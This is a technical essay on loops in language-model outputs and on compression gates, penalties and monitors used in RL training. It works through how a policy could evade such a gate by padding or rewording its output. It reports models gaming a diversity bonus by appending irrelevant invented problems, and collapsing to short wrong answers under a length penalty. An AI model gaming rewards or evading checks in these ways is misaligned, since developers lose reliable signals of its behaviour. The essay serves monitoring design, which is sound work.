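The popular sampler DRY ("don't repeat yourself") applies a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the copied stretch. To protect formatting, it restarts the count at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. In a loop of short lines, the measured length therefore stays short, so the penalty stops growing. Under DRY, 61 per cent of locked loops stayed locked when the longest stretch without one of these characters was six tokens, compared with 0.2 per cent when it was eight.

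Chen and Wang count how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, and increase the penalty exponentially with that count. They tested this on 1,800 structured outputs from five models. With each model's usual settings, 319 outputs looped up to the length limit. DRY reduced this to 150, DRY combined with the count-based penalty to 0, and the count-based penalty alone to 1. On two sets of maths problems, the count-based penalty alone did not lower accuracy, but DRY lowered it by 2.5 to 14.2 points because correct calculations often reuse the same expressions.

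### Requested repetition and training

Every penalty on repetition works against users who want repetition. Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that the LZ penalty may do worse on a request such as writing the letter "a" 100 times, but they did not measure by how much. Chen and Wang measured this effect for DRY, which cut the share of completed requests for verbatim repetition from above 90 per cent to about 10 per cent, with or without the added count. On a stricter set of copying tasks, two models succeeded in 126 and 120 of 160 attempts at their usual settings, in 29 and 17 with DRY, and in 76 and 62 with the count alone. A gate makes a similar mistake in training, but a developer can check its errors in the log, whereas a sampling penalty changes the text before anyone sees what the model would have written.

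These experiments all used finished models. During training, a sampling penalty causes another problem, because the rollouts no longer come from the policy being updated. The ZAYA1 and MiniMax-M1 teams both had trouble with rounding differences between the program that generates rollouts and the one that computes updates. MiniMax-M1's reward did not rise until the team computed the final layer more precisely. A penalty that changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of 15 creates a far bigger mismatch. The developer can include the penalty when computing the updates, but then the model learns to write with the penalty in place and may start to loop again without it.

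## What a model learns when compressibility affects its reward

A gate or a penalty makes the compression ratio part of the reward, so training can favour any change to the outputs that raises the ratio. A developer usually measures the alarm's error rates on outputs from models trained without such a reward, and those rates may no longer apply once training with it begins.

Suppose a policy writes 100 loops per batch that end in a correct answer, and a gate catches 95 of them but misses five, perhaps because they vary their wording. Suppose also that each round of training makes the kind the gate catches 10 per cent rarer and the kind it misses 10 per cent more common.

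| Rounds of training | Loops caught | Loops missed | All loops | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95% |
| 15 | 20 | 21 | 40 | 48% |
| 30 | 4 | 87 | 91 | 4% |

The policy still writes almost as many loops as it did at the start, but the gate now misses nearly all of them. The number of flags therefore falls throughout, and a developer who looked only at the flags would think the problem was nearly solved.

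This outcome requires the policy to already write a few loops that the gate misses, because training can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples. Those loops must also earn more reward than the average rollout. If honest solutions earn more, loops become rarer, whether or not the gate catches them.

All this is a prediction for compression gates, since the published results for ZAYA1's gate don't show whether the model found ways around it. The closest experiments use rewards for diversity, short answers or new actions.

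### Hiding a loop from the gate

The 1,000-token loop from the LZ77 example takes up 17,000 bits uncompressed and 375 bits compressed, a ratio of 0.02. If the policy adds k unrelated tokens, each adds 17 bits to the original size and 18 to the compressed size. The loop escapes a threshold of 0.10 when

(375 + 18k) / (17,000 + 17k) ≥ 0.10

which gives k ≥ 81.3. So 82 unrelated tokens are enough, although they make up less than 8 per cent of the output. For a loop of 10,000 tokens, the number is 1,020, or about a tenth of the loop's length.

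The extra text can be ordinary prose. At a compression ratio of 0.40, which is typical of such prose, 260 tokens hide the shorter loop. A few normal paragraphs before the loop would therefore hide it even if the policy had not learned to evade detection.

Checking each chunk still catches the loop. If the chunks have 250 tokens and the unrelated tokens come at the end, the earlier chunks contain only the loop. Each has a ratio of about 0.09 when compressed separately. If the compressor keeps its window from one chunk to the next, as ZAYA1's does, the ratio drops to about 0.003 for the later of these chunks.

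To pass the chunk check, the policy has to spread unrelated tokens over the whole loop. A later chunk of 250 tokens needs 23 of them if they are together but only about 15 if they are scattered, because each scattered token also splits a long copy into two shorter ones. The chunk check therefore doesn't require many more unrelated tokens than the whole-output check, but it does rule out the simplest trick, adding text after the answer.

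The policy can also get past a chunk check by rewording each repetition, repeating a passage longer than the window, or looping in short bursts. For example, a chunk with 100 tokens of loop and 150 of ordinary prose has a ratio of about 0.24.

These calculations show only what would pass. A policy still has to come across such an output during training and earn reward for it.

### Irrelevant text after a correct answer

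One policy did learn to add text after a correct answer in order to raise a second score. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, wanted a model to give varied answers to the same question. They converted each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and put the similarities between all the responses to a question in a table L. The bonus for response i is

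α log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

Here det is the determinant, which is larger when the embeddings point in more varied directions. L₋ᵢ is the table without response i, I is a table of the same size with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and α sets the weight of the bonus. With two responses of similarity c, the fraction is (4 − c²)/2. If α is 1, two identical responses each get a bonus of 0.41, and two unrelated ones each get 0.69.

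On grade-school maths problems, the researchers first combined this bonus with a reward for the correct final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then write something irrelevant. In one example from the paper, it works out that a girl has 110 coins, then writes a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and starts to solve it. The extra text could not lower the reward for correctness, and it made the response less like the others.

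The team then multiplied the bonus by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model got around this too. When asked how many hours a man named Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it gave the right answer, 5, and then made up and solved a new problem about walking Bobby's dog.

Replacing the answer check with a reward model that scored the whole response stopped the behaviour, but reward models can give high scores to gibberish.

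This is the closest demonstration of the padding calculation. The added text is fluent and has no obvious repetition, so it would pass a compression check, and it could keep a check on the whole output from detecting a loop earlier in the response. But a diversity bonus rewards every increase in difference, so the policy can gradually learn to add such text, whereas a gate gives no reward until the ratio crosses the threshold.

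Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested which responses should get such a bonus. Their version rewards a maths solution for wording or formulas that differ from those in the other solutions to the same problem. When they gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct responses avoided both problems.

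The length penalty removed the visible symptom, but the model still had an incentive to be different without being right. A compression gate could fail the same way if it removed loops while the reward still favoured long outputs.

It is less clear why giving the bonus only to correct responses was enough, since the model that wrote about Bobby's dog had answered correctly too. Hu and colleagues also capped their bonus and reduced its weight during training, which may explain the difference. Their measures, which compare wording and formulas instead of embeddings, may also have been harder to raise with irrelevant text.

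The paper's proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged offers little protection. Such guarantees normally require the extra term to vanish at the end of the output, but in the paper's derivation, the bonus for a whole response adds up to the diversity of the finished text. The more unusual of two correct responses therefore scores higher, and if the bonus also went to wrong responses, a large bonus could lift a wrong response above a correct one.

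### Short answers that are wrong

Penalties on length can fail in the opposite direction, since a simple one can teach a model to give up. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, trained models to reason more briefly. ("Compression" in the title means shorter reasoning, not file compression.) To avoid teaching the model to give up, they applied their penalty only when all eight rollouts for a problem were correct. Rollouts no longer than the median then keep the full reward of 1, and above the median the reward falls linearly to 0 for the longest rollout.

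Suppose four of the eight rollouts have up to 8,000 tokens and the others have 12,000, 14,000, 16,000 and 18,000. The median is 10,000, so the four short ones get 1 each and the others get 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.69.

At first this worked well. In the main experiment, average length fell by 18.8 per cent with a loss of 0.3 points of accuracy on competition maths, and later by 37.5 per cent with a loss of 2.7 points. But with longer training, accuracy collapsed in every experiment, and sooner when more of the batch consisted of problems the model had already mastered. The collapsed models gave a wrong final answer at once, without any reasoning, rather than producing loops or nonsense.

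Li and colleagues attribute this to how the training method compares rollouts. In the example, the longest correct rollout scores 0.69 below its group's average, so training pushes the model away from it. If all eight rollouts are wrong, each scores exactly the group's average of 0, so training doesn't push the model away from any of them, however short they are.

The experiments show only that the model ended up giving short wrong answers, though the researchers describe this as failing on purpose. Training may have kept shortening the model's reasoning on easy problems until its reasoning on hard ones became shorter too, and nothing then corrected it. In either case, the researchers' remedy is to stop this phase of training when accuracy begins a sustained decline, then train for accuracy alone.

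A low-ratio compression alarm would miss such short outputs, but a minimum length or a plot of accuracy would catch them.

The style of the reasoning changed well before the collapse. Full sentences shrank to fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd", and words like "but" and "however" became rarer. These connecting words are among the most predictable parts of a text, so removing them probably raises the compression ratio of the remaining text. If so, a developer who set a threshold using the earlier style would need to measure the normal range again. Later training for accuracy largely reversed the change in style.

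The habit also spread to other tasks. After training on maths alone, one model's responses were 22 to 35 per cent shorter on code, logic puzzles, science questions, general knowledge and instruction following. The effect of a compression gate used only on maths might spread in the same way, making a model write fewer tables in other tasks. Nobody has shown this for a gate, but a developer can test for it by asking the trained model for legitimate repetition that a gate would flag.

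Li and colleagues also tried cutting responses off at the target length instead of penalising them. Training became unstable, responses grew longer on average, and many contained meaningless repeated patterns in the middle or at the end, the kind of repetition a loop alarm is meant to detect.

### When file size is the whole reward

Image generators provide the clearest example of training with compressibility itself as the goal. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded an image generator for small JPEG files and, in separate training, for large ones. All the images had the same dimensions, so file size depended only on their content. The model learned to remove backgrounds and smooth subjects when rewarded for small files, and to add fine-grained noise when rewarded for large ones.

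Unlike zlib, JPEG discards some detail, but one would expect both results from any compressor. Each reward pushed the images towards one end of the range between flat colour and noise, and neither penalised going past a good picture.

### Tasks in which simplicity helps

A preference for compressible behaviour can also improve performance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) trained agents to control simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker and a fish. Good solutions to these tasks tend to be repetitive, since running and walking repeat the same few movements.

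Their agent, LZ-SAC, extends a standard method called Soft Actor-Critic, or SAC. At each step, a fast compressor called LZ4 measures how much the next action adds to the compressed record of recent actions. The reward becomes

r − α (log π + extra compressed length)

where r is the reward for the task, π is the probability density the policy gave to the action, and α is usually 0.1. The log π term, which SAC also has, encourages some randomness. The last term is the quantity C(xy) − C(x) from the comparison of an output with its prompt. There it helped to detect copying, and here it rewards the agent for repeating itself.

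Across eight tasks with five training runs each, LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC on most, often finished with a higher score, and at worst matched it. Making SAC less random did not make it perform as well as LZ-SAC, so the benefit came from regularity over time, not just from steadier individual actions. LZ-SAC also scored highest with noise added to the agents' observations, although at the highest noise level it kept only 28 per cent of its normal score.

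The compressibility term worked because it was small relative to the task reward and encouraged useful behavior. An agent that repeats a useless movement produces an action record that compresses well, but it earns little task reward. A verifier that checks only the final answer can still reward a repetitive output if that answer is correct.

The format of the data affects what counts as simple. The actions are continuous numbers between −1 and 1, which rarely repeat exactly, so Saanum and colleagues multiply them by 100 and round down before compressing them. This makes 0.731 and 0.739 identical but keeps 0.739 and 0.741 different, although the second pair is closer together. The program also writes the values for all the joints one after another at each step, so one joint moving irregularly interrupts repeated sequences that the compressor could otherwise match. A smooth swing may also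 look irregular to the compressor if its period doesn't fit a whole number of steps. The researchers note that the choice of compressor determines which sequences the agent favours.

The paper also tests an agent called SPAC, which replaces LZ4 with a neural network that learns to predict the agent's actions. It can earn reward by acting in ways that are easy for the network to learn. It held some joints still and switched others between two extreme positions. SPAC did better than LZ-SAC on two tasks, but scored only about three quarters as high on the running, walking and hopping tasks. The same risk applies to a reward based on code length under a language model if that model keeps learning from the policy's outputs, whereas a fixed compressor can't adapt in this way.

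In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) rewarded a simulated robot arm for tidy arrangements of blocks. For each pair of blocks, a program records the horizontal distance between them along two axes, rounded to a grid. The reward is minus the entropy of these records, so it is highest when the same distances recur.

Three blocks in an evenly spaced row have distances of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), with an entropy of 0.92 bits. Three blocks with three different distances have an entropy of 1.58 bits. In a tower, every distance is (0, 0), so the entropy is zero, the lowest possible. The tower scores better than the row only because the researchers left out height. When they included it, a tower and a row on the table scored the same.

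The robot first played with six blocks without a task, and from this it learned a model of how blocks move. The researchers then tested this model on tasks the robot had not practised. They compared the regularity reward with a reward for *uncertainty*, which leads the robot to situations where several learned models predict different outcomes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Uncertainty only | Regularity only | Both |
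|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of three blocks | 40 | 64 | 75 |
| Pyramid of five blocks | 14 | 25 | 49 |
| Picking up and placing six blocks | 90 | 74 | 90 |
| Throwing | 49 | 21 | 32 |
| Flipping | 73 | 65 | 63 |

The regularity reward helped with building and hurt throwing. With regularity as the only reward, the robot could arrange the blocks in a row and then leave them alone for the rest of the session, because any further movement might spoil the pattern. This is a physical version of a degenerate output. The robot did not always stay in this state, because its learned model sometimes wrongly predicted that it could reach a better arrangement.

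### Rewards for unpredictability

The robot's uncertainty reward is one of a family of *curiosity rewards*, which encourage an agent to reach situations it can't yet predict. A similar reward for text, such as a bonus for a high compression ratio meant to discourage loops, would favour noise. A random token from the 131,072-token vocabulary used earlier has a code length of 17 bits, while a token of ordinary prose has a code length of about 5 bits under a good language model. A policy rewarded in proportion to code length would therefore get more than three times as much reward for random tokens as for ordinary prose.

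The simplest curiosity methods reward an agent for its prediction errors, and they have the same flaw. An agent watching random static never learns to predict it, so it keeps receiving the reward. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Measuring disagreement between several models reduces the problem, because well-trained models can agree that a coin flip is 50–50. But the problem remained for the robot. Sancaktar and colleagues found that rewarding uncertainty alone led to more flipping and fewer blocks held or stacked in the air. Tiny differences at the start of a throw lead to very different results, so imperfect models continue to disagree about the outcome.

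A text experiment shows the same trade-off. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues reduced the weight of the identity matrix I in their diversity formula to a tenth, which makes the bonus much more sensitive to similar responses. On a set of general instructions, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward that avoids both extremes by measuring *compression progress*, the amount by which learning shortens the code for what the agent has seen. Random tokens take 17 bits each before and after learning, and a loop takes almost no bits either time, so neither is rewarded. If learning cuts the code for some new material from 10 bits per token to 6, the reward is 4 bits per token. Sancaktar and colleagues consider this a strong signal for curiosity, but say it is unclear how to predict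 and optimise it efficiently. It would also be awkward to use for checking single rollouts, because each measurement requires the model to learn first.

### Training against repeated actions

Training against a repetition detector can have results other than evasion. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked with *agents*, language models that carry out a task by calling software tools step by step. These agents often repeat a call and get the same reply. Their detector counts a step as a loop if both the call and the reply exactly match those of an earlier step, apart from spacing and the order of the call's inputs.

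The problem is worse when the agent has to replace its older history with a summary. On a set of programming-based tasks called CodeGym, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of tasks with its full history and 57.3 per cent with summaries.

DeLoop turns these failures into training data. For each looping call, a program finds the first later step in the same attempt that neither loops nor repeats that call. DeLoop trains the model to prefer that step to the looping call at the point where the loop occurred. The method doesn't need correct answers or a judge. In the paper's example, the agent keeps searching a grid for an unvisited server and getting the same location. The preferred step is to mark that server as visited.

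After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1 per cent of tasks, and its success rate rose from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. Larger models' success rates also rose, from 45.1 to 52.3 per cent for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

An agent could pass an exact-match detector by changing a detail in each repeated call. The step counts suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. Before training, Qwen3-8B took 15.0 steps per task, about 3.7 of which were loops. After training, it took 4.7 steps, about 0.1 of which were loops. If the agent had merely disguised its repeats, they would have been counted as non-loop steps and that number should have risen, but it fell from about 11.3 to 4.6. Repeated calls that returned new information also became rarer, falling from 10.6 to 5.8 per cent of steps, though loops declined much more. These figures don't count near-duplicates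 directly, so some disguised repeats could remain among the non-loop steps.

The trained agent also stops earlier, which reduces loops without improving its choice of action. The researchers replayed 250 situations in which the untrained agent had looped and noted the next action. The share of looping calls fell from 15.6 to 6.0 per cent, and the share of actions that declared the task finished rose from 3.6 to 24.0 per cent. The share that matched the recorded way out stayed at about 20 per cent.

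With a higher learning rate, the agent mostly learned to stop early. Its loop rate fell to 0.7 per cent, but it took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate dropped to 19.3 per cent. This resembles the collapse under the length penalty, where very short outputs also satisfied the measure. Milder training does more than make agents stop sooner, since the larger models improved with it.

Two things probably explain why DeLoop did not lead to obvious evasion. First, each pair shows the model something better to do, whereas a penalty only shows it what to avoid. Second, the program collected the pairs once, from the untrained model. The detector never scored the new model's outputs, so the model could not gain anything by disguising a repeat.

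The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also used the same detector as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, where it scored fresh outputs throughout. That reduced the loop rate to 15.0 per cent, with a success rate of 24.7 per cent and 6.4 steps per task. Again, the number of steps gives no sign that the agent replaced exact repeats with disguised ones. So evasion isn't inevitable, at least in one training run of this length. The agent also has less reason to disguise a repeated call, which gains it nothing, than a loop of text, which can earn reward through a flawed reward model or a bonus for length.

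### How much pressure each response creates

The choice between a gate, a graded penalty and a monitor determines how strongly training pushes the compression ratio up. Suppose a policy writes correct answers with varying amounts of repetition. The gate sets the reward to 0 when the ratio is below 0.10. The graded penalty reduces the reward in proportion to how far the ratio is below 0.40. The monitor records the ratio without changing the reward.

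| Ratio | Reward with gate | Reward with graded penalty | Reward with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the gate, raising the ratio from 0.02 to 0.05 doesn't increase the reward, so training gives the policy no signal about how to pass the 0.10 threshold. But rollouts just above 0.10 get the full reward, so once some occur, ratios will probably cluster slightly above the threshold. A developer can check for this by plotting the ratios.

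With the graded penalty, every small increase in the compression ratio raises the reward. That helps if the policy responds by looping less, but it also rewards the policy for scattering tokens that break up the copies. The penalty also lowers the reward for many more good answers than the gate does. For example, a correct table with a ratio of 0.20 keeps its full reward under the gate but loses half of it under the penalty.

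GRPO can amplify a tiny penalty because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 rollouts for a question are correct, and a penalty gives half of them a reward of 1.00 and the other half 0.99, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had been right and half wrong. Lowering the weight of the penalty would not change this. A graded penalty should therefore be zero throughout the normal range of compressibility, so that ordinary differences between good answers have no effect.

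A monitor puts no such pressure on the text, but it doesn't stop loops from spreading either. In a test with the DeLoop agents, Chen, Singh and colleagues added a check outside training, a program that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about as often as without the blocker (69.8 per cent). Training with DeLoop lowered the rate to 13.6 per cent.

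A developer can combine the two by using one check in the reward and keeping another out of it. Suppose the second check catches 80 per cent of all loops, including disguised ones. In the example at the start of this section, the gate's flags fall from 95 to 20 and then to 4, while the second check's flags fall from 80 to 32 and then rise to 73. This divergence shows that the policy is evading the gate. If both counts had kept falling, it would probably mean that the policy had stopped looping.

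The second check has to fail in different ways from the first. Another zlib threshold would miss the same reworded loops, but a language model or a human reader might catch them. Wong and colleagues found that policies can learn the patterns in a real detector's errors, which is another reason to keep the second check out of the reward.

A monitor can still influence training indirectly if the developer uses it to choose between saved versions of the model, but that pressure is much weaker. Picking the best of 32 versions is a single choice, while a run of 1,000 updates with 256 rollouts each applies a gate 256,000 times. If the developer later adds the second check to the reward, the policy can start to adapt to it too, and the monitor needs a new check.
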